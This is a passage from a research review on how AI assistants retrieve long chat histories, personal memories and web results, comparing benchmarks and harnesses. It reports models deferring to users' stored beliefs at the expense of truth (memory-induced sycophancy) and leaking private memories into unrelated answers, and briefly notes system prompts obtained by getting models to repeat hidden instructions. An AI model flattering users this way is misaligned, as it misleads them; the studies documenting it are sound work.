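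The model probably stopped searching too soon. It got 43% of the questions wrong but searched further on a smaller share, so it must have answered some incorrectly after only one retrieval. AMA-Agent took an average of 1.7 seconds to retrieve and answer, and 8.5 seconds including the time to build the graph, compared with 12.1 seconds for HippoRAG's second version.

These results come from the system's own designers. When Chen and colleagues ran AMA-Agent on three of the six kinds of record, it scored between 10% and 31%. They filled gaps in the released code from the published description and graded strictly, so neither set of results settles how good the system is. The pattern of tool use is more informative than the scores.

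In *MemMachine* (2026), a model call makes the same choice before any search by sorting the questions. On HotpotQA, it sent 36% straight to plain retrieval, and the sorting used about 1,244 tokens. A question that needed a chain of searches used about 5,732 tokens, with a limit of three rounds. A low limit seems to do little harm, since the agent in *TA-Mem* (2026) settled 97.73% of questions about long conversations within four rounds.

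### The harness around the search tool

In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested different agent setups on the same chat histories. They used 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, and gave each agent either grep or embedding search. The search results either appeared directly in the context or went into a file that the model had to open. These are four of the ten combinations of model and harness they tested. Chronos is their own harness.

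| Model and harness | grep, in context | grep, in a file | Embeddings, in context | Embeddings, in a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7% | 68.1% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 89.7% | 87.1% | 81.9% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1% | 55.2% | 75.9% | 67.2% |

When search results went directly into the context, grep scored higher than embedding search in all ten combinations, probably because LongMemEval's answers often depend on exact dates, counts and names. When results went to a file, embedding search scored higher in five of the ten. The largest change was in Codex, where GPT-5.4's score with grep fell 38 points when the results went to a file. The model has to make a second request to read the file, and a model that searches correctly can still fail to open the file or use what it found.

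The differences between harnesses are harder to interpret. Chronos puts 15 embedding results into the context before the model's first search and adapts its instructions to the type of question, so its scores don't measure model-requested retrieval alone. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, with grep and the full history, scored 76.7% in the first experiment but 94.0% in a second experiment with apparently the same setup. Sen and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is as large as the gap between harnesses in the first experiment.

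### Starting the search and repeating it

Unlike a fixed pipeline, a search agent lets the model decide whether to search, write the query, and search again after reading the results. Most of the comparisons above change all three at once, and often the search tool as well.

The cleanest test of repetition is ReFind, the system in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*. A model searches an unmodified chat archive by keyword for up to four rounds and saves useful passages, and a separate call then answers from them. The tool ranks each exchange *c* by combining two rankings:

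$$\text{RRF}(c) = \frac{1}{60 + r_1(c)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_2(c)}$$

Here *r*₁ is the exchange's own rank for the query and *r*₂ is the rank of its whole conversation, so an exchange scores higher if its neighbours match too. The tool also returns the two exchanges on either side, can filter by date, and skips conversations it has already returned.

The experiment used GPT-5-mini throughout. In the control condition, the model wrote one query, and the harness passed every result to the answering call.

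| Version | 50 questions, about 115,000 tokens of history each | 15 questions, about 500,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| Several searches | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| Several searches with a plain keyword tool | 78.7% | 82.2% |

Repeating the search added 8.5 points on the shorter histories and 20.4 on the longer ones, although the larger gain amounts to only about three questions. On the shorter histories, repeated searching took about 41 seconds per question, compared with 15 for a single search. The choice of tool mattered at least as much as repetition there, since one search with the better tool beat several with the plain one.

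*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) found that a second round also helps a much simpler system, plain retrieval over raw history. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the second round raised accuracy on LongMemEval from 82.0% to 90.0%. It helped in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and on LongMemEval two-round retrieval was more accurate than all eleven dedicated memory systems with each of the three models. AutoMEM's full loop gained less, 3.8 points over its single pass on LoCoMo, and it could also send the whole history, which the single pass could not.

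None of these studies isolates the effect of who starts the search. In ReFind, the model writes the first query in every version and is instructed to gather evidence, so it never decides whether a search is worthwhile. A fixed embedding pipeline scored 80.0% and 26.7% on the same two sets, but those scores come from an earlier paper and a different search method. A proper test would keep the tool and the number of rounds the same and change only whether the harness or the model starts the search.

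*LabBook* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the agent or the harness should choose the text. Its agent improves a program over 30 attempts and can search the log of earlier ones. When the harness instead injected the best-scoring earlier attempt each time, the final score fell from 0.9935 to 0.7936 on a delivery-routing problem and from 0.9452 to 0.8988 on a geometry problem. Showing every earlier attempt also did worse than letting the agent choose. Always picking the top scorer is a crude rule, and a better one might narrow the gap.

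### When the model does not look

Nearly all the questions in these benchmarks make it clear that the answer is in the record. For example, a model cannot know from training how old a user was when Alex was born. The prompts usually mention the archive too. The gains from searching depend on these signals. On InMind, whose indirect questions lack them, even repeated searching rarely found the needed fact. Web search agents get a mix of questions, many of which a model can answer without searching.

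A model may not search a conversation history even when the prompt tells it where to look. Peng's prompt named the file that held the conversation and asked a question about it. GPT-4o-mini opened the file for about three-quarters of the questions in Codex, but almost never in Claude Code. It scored 28% in Codex and 29% in Claude Code, compared with 74% when the whole conversation was in its context.

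For Claude Opus 5.5, the choice affected cost more than accuracy. The model scored 99% for $6.95 in Pi, a small open-source coding agent, and 95% for $17.84 with the full conversation in context. Most of the four-point lead came from photo captions that only the agents could read. On the 88 questions that did not depend on photos, the two setups differed by one answer.

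## Personal memories injected into unrelated conversations

Unlike questions about a long record, most messages to a chat assistant have nothing to do with the user's past. When someone wants an email rewritten or a film recommended, nearly everything the assistant has stored about them is irrelevant. Answers on InMind went wrong because a fact was missing, but including a fact can also make an answer go wrong, even if the fact is true and nobody has tampered with it.

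### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini bring back

The companies describe their memory features loosely and change them often, so descriptions need dates. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, ChatGPT continually updates a summary of useful context about the user. It can also draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the user's history for every response. OpenAI does not say whether the harness or the model decides when to look, or whether the whole summary goes into every context.

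In *Silnější základ pro paměť ChatGPT* (2026), the Czech version of an announcement from 4 June, OpenAI presents its new memory system as a remedy for outdated and incorrect memories. OpenAI tracks whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences, and stays current. These criteria don't cover whether ChatGPT leaves out a remembered fact when it doesn't apply.

Claude has a search tool and a separate memory. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of August 2026, searches of past chats appear in the conversation as tool calls, so they are model-requested retrieval. Claude also saves short notes by topic as the user chats and carries them into new conversations. Anthropic does not specify whether the harness loads all the topics at the start or Claude opens them when needed. Some Enterprise customers still have an older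 version, a summary that Anthropic rebuilds every 24 hours and supplies as standing context to every new conversation outside a project.

Claude once relied on search alone to recall past conversations. The software developer Simon Willison learned of its two search tools by prompting the model to list them, which is weaker evidence than documentation. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the general design in BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, saying Claude would search only when told to and would not build a user profile. Anthropic extended persistent memory to all users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University.

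*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts extracted in 2025, which suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. People extract these prompts by getting a model to repeat its hidden instructions, and for Gemini they are the only evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed their systems, and Google may have too.

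### Leakage and agreement

Cross-domain leakage happens when a fact from one part of a person's life shapes an answer about another part, where it is irrelevant. In an example from PersistBench, a user is nervous about meeting a partner's friends at a party and asks for conversation starters. The stored memories include the user's love of Lego and having been bullied over science fiction. Models recommended the user's private hobbies as topics, including interests tied to the bullying.

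Memory-induced sycophancy occurs when an assistant agrees with a user's stored beliefs at the expense of truth. For example, an assistant might save that a user distrusts index funds. When the user neutrally asks months later how people usually save for retirement, the assistant might leave out index funds or exaggerate their risks. The user would then get a worse answer than someone with no saved memories, and would have no way of noticing.

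A rule against using memories from one domain in another would not work, because a good macaron recipe can depend on a fact about the user's health. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore do not count useful cross-domain memories as leakage, and they test separately whether models use a memory when they should.

### How often stored facts distort answers

PersistBench has 500 tasks, each pairing a request with 4 to 16 memories. 200 tasks test leakage, 200 test agreement and 100 test useful memory. All the memories go into the system prompt, so the main results concern context that is always present. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model write candidate tasks, then used a search procedure to refine those that most clearly made three other models fail. They checked the remaining tasks on three more models, and human reviewers checked every task.

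Each of 18 models answered every leakage and agreement task three times, and failed a task if a judge model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, marked any of the three answers as a failure. Models had only one attempt at the useful memory tasks. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage, 97.8% for agreement and 16.5% for useful memory. The table shows six of the models, with the failure rate for a single answer alongside the headline rate.

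| Model | Leakage, one answer | Leakage, any of three | Agreement, one answer | Agreement, any of three | Useful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 36.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18.0% | 76.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 55.0% | 86.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
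| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 76.0% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |

These rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the search procedure favoured tasks that models fail. The judge was also strict. A person who scored 52 leakage answers accepted about a third of those the judge had failed. The ranking of models is more reliable, since it closely matched the ranking from six human raters. Leakage is not inevitable when memories are in the context. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 leaked in few single answers, and Opus 4.5 also used nearly all the useful memories. GPT-4o leaked little partly because it used memories less in general.

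The memories themselves cause most of the failures. Pulipaka and colleagues reran a subset of tasks with memories from other, randomly chosen tasks. Across the models tested, the range of leakage rates fell from 4–59.5% to 2–20%, and the range of agreement failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. With no memories at all, five models still failed about 30% of the agreement tasks. Some of that is ordinary flattery, but the judge could read the stored beliefs even when the model could not, so it may have counted answers that matched those beliefs by chance as deference.

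*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asks 1,700 questions about 20 people from the LoCoMo conversations. It combines six models with plain retrieval and three dedicated memory systems, and compares each setup with the same model without memory. The harness retrieves memories for each question instead of supplying them all. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The results for GPT-4o-mini follow.

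| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Questions that only look related | Resisting false claims | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 38.6 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 37.8 | 40.5 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 41.9 |

Across all the models, memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%, with plain retrieval lowering it least. MemOS was much better than plain retrieval at recalling facts when asked (77.9% against 48.7% on LoCoMo), but it did more harm in conversations that didn't call for them.

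The first two columns flatter the model without memory, since it has no personal facts to bring up. A third of the overall score also depends on repetition, the variety of a model's answers to related questions:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)$$

Here *N* is the number of answers and **e***ᵢ* is the embedding of answer *i*, so *S* falls as the answers become more similar. Someone who asks several questions about their garden may want answers that share a theme, so a lower score is not always bad. The column on false claims is the most worrying, because a model without memory can fail there too. GPT-4o-mini's score more than halved with plain retrieval.

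### Choosing the wrong memory and overusing the right one

A stored fact can spoil an answer in two ways. The harness may put an irrelevant memory in the context, or the model may act on an irrelevant memory or give a relevant one too much weight. Better retrieval can fix only the first problem.

Hu and colleagues found that memory systems returned many entries even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. Most of those entries bore little resemblance to the question, so a minimum similarity score would have removed them. It would not help with questions that only look related, for which MemU returned memories with an average similarity of around 80%. In an extreme example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a user asks what to do about a friend who said, "I just need some space to figure things out." The user's former partner had ended their relationship with those exact words.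 No measure of wording would reject that memory, even though it has nothing to do with the friend.

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) put the stored preference directly in the context, so that any failure came from how the model used it rather than from retrieval. The model had to decide whether to ignore the preference, use it to support the answer or let it dominate the answer. For example, a taste for music with a strong rhythm should not affect a request for audio to fall asleep to. Their test set has 953 hand-checked pairs, and they prompted the models to judge whether the preference applied.

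When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people did so 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. With several preferences in the context, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases and the models in 2% to 6%. These results only partly support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, because Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the four, did worst.

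Hu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They measured attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different parts of its context, and found that models gave memories more than twice as much attention per token as they gave the user's question. This pattern fits the behaviour, though attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested selection directly by filtering the same memories in two ways. The first filter kept only memories whose similarity to the request passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut average leakage from 50% to 0% and agreement failures from 88% to 14%. It also raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%, so the filter worked mainly by discarding nearly all memories. The second filter used a separate small model, GPT-OSS-20B, to pick the memories to pass on. Leakage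 fell from 50% to 31%, failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%, and agreement failures hardly changed.

Poor selection therefore explains part of the leakage but little of the agreement, probably because a stored opinion about index funds is relevant to a question about saving. Even a good filter would pass it on, and the fault would lie in how the model uses it.

### Remedies and their cost

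*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that keeps every memory in the context and changes only the layout. A language model sorts the memories under headings such as health, finance and employment. In the best version, the model can also add up to two headings of its own. The paper compares this method with instructions from Pulipaka and colleagues and with a similarity threshold, using seven models on PersistBench. The table gives average failure rates.

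| How the model received the memories | Leakage | Agreement | Useful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56% | 97% | 23% |
| Grouped by domain | 47% | 95% | 21% |
| Plain list, told to ignore memories by default | 28% | 85% | 32% |
| Grouped by domain, told to ignore memories by default | 25% | 85% | 31% |
| Plain list, told to apply a detailed relevance test | 43% | 91% | 22% |
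| Only memories above a similarity of 0.5 | 24% | 92% | 71% |

Grouping lowered leakage by 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2% to 47.4%, with no loss of useful personalization. Preparing both grouped and tree-shaped versions of 500 sets of memories cost between $0.35 and $6.11, depending on the model. A fixed set of eleven headings lowered leakage by only 5.7 points and made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse.

Grouping memories under headings might do more harm in real use than this test could show. If headings lead a model to check only the section that matches the request, it might miss a nut allergy filed under health when someone asks for macarons. PersistBench's useful memories are mostly directly relevant to the request, and Hannoon and colleagues did not test tasks like those in InMind. They also used small sets of at most 16 memories.

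Instructing a model to ignore memories unless they are strictly necessary halved leakage, but the effect varied widely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, leakage fell from 64% to 4%, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 0% to 47%. Instructions that work for one model can also fail for another. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to write a prompt that balanced the harms of memory against its benefits, and the gains came mostly from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hannoon and colleagues tested the same prompt on seven models, not including those two, and leakage was still 56.2%.

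Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried five ways of checking or condensing memories after retrieval. Methods that raised the OP-Bench score by up to 20% often lowered recall on LoCoMo by up to 8.5%, and methods that preserved recall raised the score by at most 6.7%. On OP-Bench, all of them still scored well below the model without memory.

Feng and colleagues' method, RP-Reasoner, asks how the user would have phrased the request under each possible intention:

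$$P(i \mid m, q) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\, P(i \mid m)$$

Here *i* is the intention, *m* the stored preferences and *q* the request. Someone who wanted music with a strong rhythm would be unlikely to ask for sleep audio, so the method discounts that preference. It improved the accuracy of predicted intentions by about 35% and reduced the severity of errors by 26%. Ignoring every preference would not produce that gain in accuracy, because accuracy also counts cases where the preference should matter. RP-Reasoner also fixed nearly 80% of known bad answers from a commercial assistant, but that test included only bad answers, so it did not measure how many good answers the method would make worse.

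Companies can also limit what an assistant stores. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health or religious beliefs unless the user turns them on. This keeps some of the most intrusive facts out of unrelated answers, but it also means that Claude would not save a nut allergy by default. Anthropic bars Claude from saving immigration status even on request, so Claude's memory could not help a user like the one in InMind who was planning a trip during a pending residence application.

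### What users prefer

Benchmarks rely on someone other than the user to judge when a memory is welcome. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead had 87 people judge answers to their own past questions. For each question, the researchers retrieved nine memories by similarity and had the same model answer once with them and once without. The memories came from the participants' ChatGPT accounts and notes about recent events.

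| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People preferred answers with memory about as often as answers without it, a much milder result than the benchmarks suggest. Under the middle instruction, they preferred answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%), but answers without it from Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5% to 30.7%). The researchers chose questions for which memory had substantially changed the answer, so these figures don't represent typical use.

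Automatic judges chose answers that used memory more often than people did. On 291 pairs of answers where people had a strong preference, people chose the one with memory 45.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a GPT-5.2 judge and 81.1% for a widely available scoring model. A developer who tuned an assistant to score well with such judges would probably make it too personal.

The researchers therefore trained a model on people's choices. It predicted them correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the GPT-5.2 judge and 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memory. There is little room to do better, because people who repeated the task three days later stuck to their own strong preferences only 73.9% of the time. More headings and greater length predicted choices better than anything about memory. The researchers have not used this model to train an assistant, so its effect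 on leakage is unknown, as is how much useful personalization would be lost.

### Whether a search tool avoids the harm

If a model has to request memories, no stored fact can leak into a rewritten email unless the model runs a search. Claude's original design, which searched only when the user asked, should have prevented nearly all such leaks. It would also have missed the nut allergy unless the user thought to ask for a search.

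If the model can search on its own initiative, leakage should be rarer but still possible. A search usually returns several results, and the model then has to ignore the irrelevant ones. Feng and colleagues found that models do this badly. The small model that filtered memories for PersistBench had to make a similar judgment about relevance, and leakage remained at 31%. A stronger model might choose better. A search tool should help least with the tendency to agree too readily with the user, because a model that looks up a user's opinions on a subject before answering will find the belief that could distort the answer.

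Of these studies, Pulipaka and colleagues' filtering experiment comes closest to comparing the two designs on the same memories, but it tested only automatic injection. The answering model received every memory, the most similar ones, or those picked by another model, and it never called a tool. A direct test would run the same model on the same tasks, once with the memories in the system prompt and once with them behind a search tool. It would also have to count the useful memories the model missed, because a model that never searched would score perfectly on leakage.

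## Web search: always, never or when the model asks

A model has already learned much of what is on the web, but not a user's own records, so many questions need no web search. A harness can search for every question, never search, or let the model decide. Besides wasting time, a poor choice can cause errors, because search results can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one or to answer a question that has no answer.

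### A short history, 2020 to 2024

Early retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues named in 2020, always retrieved. The harness ran one similarity search per question, whether the question was about the capital of France or an obscure village. Researchers then proposed several rules for skipping the search.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, decided when to retrieve based on how well known the question's subject was. Models answered well about famous people and places and badly about little-known ones, so the harness retrieved only when the subject's Wikipedia page had fewer views than a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each type of fact, such as birthplaces or occupations.

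FLARE, a method that Jiang, Xu and colleagues published in 2023, uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to search. The model drafts its next sentence, and the harness checks the probability the model gave each word. If any probability is too low, the harness searches with the draft as the query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

Self-RAG, from Asai, Wu and colleagues in the same year, lets the model decide when to search. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model is trained to output a special marker to request a search. It also learns to use other markers to grade the retrieved passages and its own answer.

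Adaptive-RAG, which Jeong, Baek and colleagues published in 2024, uses a small classifier to estimate how complex each question is before the model answers. The classifier then chooses between no retrieval, one search and several rounds of search.

Under all of these rules except Self-RAG's, something outside the model decides whether to search. In today's agents, the model has more control than in Self-RAG, because it chooses how the search proceeds as well as whether to start one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) defines agentic retrieval by who makes these choices, not by how many searches take place.

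### Questions that have no answer

A model that controls its own searches may search even when searching can't help. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some are ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). A good response withholds a definite answer and may, for example, correct the premise or ask which Georgia the user means. The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and topic, such as how many cubs a tiger has.

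Nine models answered the questions without tools and then with a Wikipedia search tool that they could call up to ten times. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. A human checked 100 of its verdicts on unanswerable questions and agreed with 84. The table shows results for four of the models and the average that Xie and colleagues report for all nine.

| Model | Right answers, no search | Right answers, with search | Correct refusals, no search | Correct refusals, with search |
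|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% | 71.7% | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 62.2% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% | 54.2% | 60.8% | 27.5% |
| Average of nine | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |

On average, search raised the share of correct answers by 13.3 percentage points and lowered the share of correct refusals by 7 points. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%. More than half of the fall in refusals comes from Hermes3-3B, a very small model. For the other eight models, correct refusals fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. So for most of these models, the gain from having a search tool outweighed the loss.

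Models refused to answer less often with search because few search results indicated that a question had no answer. Only 13% to 22% did, probably because people seldom write about what nobody knows. Models refused in 89% to 99% of cases when every document retrieved for an unanswerable question indicated that it had no answer, compared with only 16% to 20% when every document seemed to support some answer.

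Changing the prompt raised refusals more than adding documents did. When Xie and colleagues told six of the models that refusing was acceptable, correct refusals rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while right answers fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding ten artificial documents for each question, all stating that the question had no answer, raised refusals by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search often ranked these documents too low to return them.

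### Tokens Per Correctness

To weigh accuracy against effort, Xie and colleagues define Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), the average cost of one correct response, where a justified refusal counts as correct:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question *q*, *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* the number it reads and *s* the number of searches. The weights express all three in output tokens, so reading four tokens counts as much as writing one, and a search counts as much as writing 500.

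Suppose a model answers ten questions without search, reading 100 tokens and writing 200 for each. The weighted total per question is 200 + 25 = 225, and if five responses are correct, TPC is 2,250 / 5 = 450. With search, the model reads 4,000 tokens per question, writes 200 and searches twice, so the weighted total per question is 200 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,200. If six responses are correct, TPC is 22,000 / 6, or about 3,667. Search produces one more correct response but adds 19,750 to the total for the ten questions. In the experiment, average TPC doubled, from 381.9 without search to 765.0 with it.

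The weight of 500 output tokens per search appears to be a mistake. Xie and colleagues derive it from prices of $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. With that weight, TPC in the example would be about 29,800. The reported TPC values also vary between experiments. For o4-mini, TPC is 1,019.5 in the main comparison, which allows up to ten searches, but 7,490 in a separate experiment that allows up to nine. TPC is therefore more useful for comparing conditions within one experiment than for measuring real cost.

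In the experiment that varied the search limit, o4-mini's share of correct responses, averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions, rose from 57.4% with no searches to 59.9% with one and 60.9% with three. It never rose higher, even with a limit of 19. Over the same range, correct refusals fell from 52.3% to 46.3% and TPC rose from 722 to 9,120.

### Noise, effort and long conversations

Poor search results made models search more. When Xie and colleagues replaced the current Wikipedia with C5, a noisy collection of web pages without Wikipedia, average TPC for six models rose 3.6-fold, from 732.5 to 2,606.7. Right answers fell by only 1.3 points, so the models apparently made up for bad results by reading more of them. Live web search produced the most right answers (72.3%) and the fewest correct refusals (46.5%).

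Higher reasoning effort also raised TPC. When o4-mini went from low to high effort, its TPC almost tripled, from 517 to 1,492, while its right answers rose by half a point and its correct refusals fell by 1.2 points, changes too small to mean much. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, a version built for long investigations, had a TPC of 38,900, over 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search.

GPT-4o-mini refused an unanswerable question less often if the user had already asked several answerable ones, but its refusal rate stayed about the same if the earlier questions were also unanswerable. In both cases, TPC rose with the length of the conversation. The test used only this model.

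Xie and colleagues also measured over-searching directly by taking correct responses, cutting off the model's searches one at a time, and checking how many it needed to be correct. Six models made an average of 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The mechanism, in which a model treats an unanswerable question as a sign that it should search more, is more likely to have lasted.

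### When searching longer goes with being wrong

Short factual questions rarely need a long search. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, studied much harder questions, which require an agent to combine clues from several documents. They gave 830 questions to six agents built on open-weight models. All six used the same harness and searched the same collection of about 100,000 documents. People had marked which documents contain the answer to each question.

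| Agent | Right answers | Marked documents found | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |

The agent with the most correct answers made the fewest searches, and the agent with the fewest correct answers made the most. This could reflect differences in model quality, so Liu and Zhu also compared agents on the same question. When some agents were right and others wrong, those that were right made 14 fewer searches on average and found a share of the marked documents that was 54 percentage points higher. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a marked document, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

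Liu and Zhu call the link an association, since an agent that cannot find the answer keeps looking. The link therefore does not show that making an agent search less would improve it, but it does mean that the extra searches rarely turn a failing run into a successful one. Within their first five searches, agents found about half of the relevant documents they would ever find, and between 77.5% and 93.6% of all searches added nothing new. Wrong runs were roughly two to three times as long as right ones.

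A limit could therefore save a lot with a modest loss of accuracy. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would keep between 86% and 92% of each agent's right answers. These figures are upper bounds, because they assumed that an agent stopped early would still give the answer it gave in the full run.

For five of the six agents, most errors occurred because the agent never found a marked document. In the remaining errors, the agent found one but still answered wrongly, which more searching could not fix. Agents could fail by settling quickly on one idea or by checking many. One question asked for the official bird of a region described by several clues. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about bordering a neighbouring country, settled on an Indian state and named a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one US state after another and reached the right answer, Idaho's mountain bluebird. On another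 question, GLM 5.1 identified the author of an article after 37 searches, while Kimi K2.6 failed to do so after 90.

Liu and Zhu also removed the search tool and put all the relevant documents in GPT-4o's context. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 59.5% for the six agents. People had marked the relevant documents in advance, so this was automatic injection with perfect selection, which no real harness could match. Part of the gap may come from the change of model, but the result still suggests that finding the right text is a bigger obstacle than using it.

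In a smaller open-web test of four agents on 200 questions, GLM 5.1 again gave the most correct answers and made the fewest searches. A language model judged the evidence because no one had marked the relevant pages.

### Models that search too little

Under-searching is harder to notice because the model still produces an answer. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested five commercial models with their providers' own search tools. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions, each with a "not enough information" option. Half were about common knowledge, and half were about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training. The search records were reliable enough to interpret for three of the models.

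GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the others, which is close to ideal. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions and answered 38 of those 39 correctly. It did not search for the other 152, and on 90 of them it chose "not enough information", although a search could have supplied it.

Part of this apparent self-knowledge came from the wording of the questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 98% to 99% of the news questions that contained a cue such as "recent" or a year, but for 77% to 82% of those without one. For Mistral Small the figures were 34% and 2%. The instructions may also have influenced the results. Most of the models received a sentence discouraging unnecessary searches, but GPT-5 mini did not because of a coding error.

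Newer models differ just as widely. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. The researchers also swapped the search instructions of two OpenAI models, using published copies that people had extracted from the models. This changed how often each model searched, but by less than the original difference between them. o4-mini searched for 478 prompts instead of 634 with GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, and GPT-5.3-chat searched for 169 instead of 140 with o4-mini's.

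They then reran the prompts each model had searched for, with search disabled, and a language model graded both sets of answers out of 5. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's factual accuracy score from 2.81 to 3.50. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched for nearly everything, scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. Its answers were more complete with search but less relevant.

Amani and colleagues also conclude that models judge well when they do not need to search, because their answers scored highest on prompts where they did not search. This evidence is weak because those prompts may have been easier. The researchers did not rerun them with search required, so it is unknown how many answers searching would have improved.

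Small models show the clearest harm from searching too little. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B searched 1.72 times per question, compared with 3.02 times for the much larger Qwen3-32B, although the small model has less stored knowledge and should need more help. It often guessed instead. Training it on successful examples from the large model helped only a little, because the large model sometimes skipped a search and used knowledge that the small one lacked.

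The researchers then kept only the examples in which the large model had looked up everything it used. After training on these, the small model made 2.47 searches per question. Its score on HotpotQA, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, was 57.6, compared with 47.9 after ordinary training. The large model scored 60.3.

When the small model skipped the search and answered from memory on the 5% of queries it was most confident about, its score fell by between 4.8 and 9.0, depending on its training. The large model lost only 0.3. Always searching therefore suits a small model much better than a large one, whose confidence is a more reliable guide to when it can skip a search.

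### Always searching compared with letting the model decide

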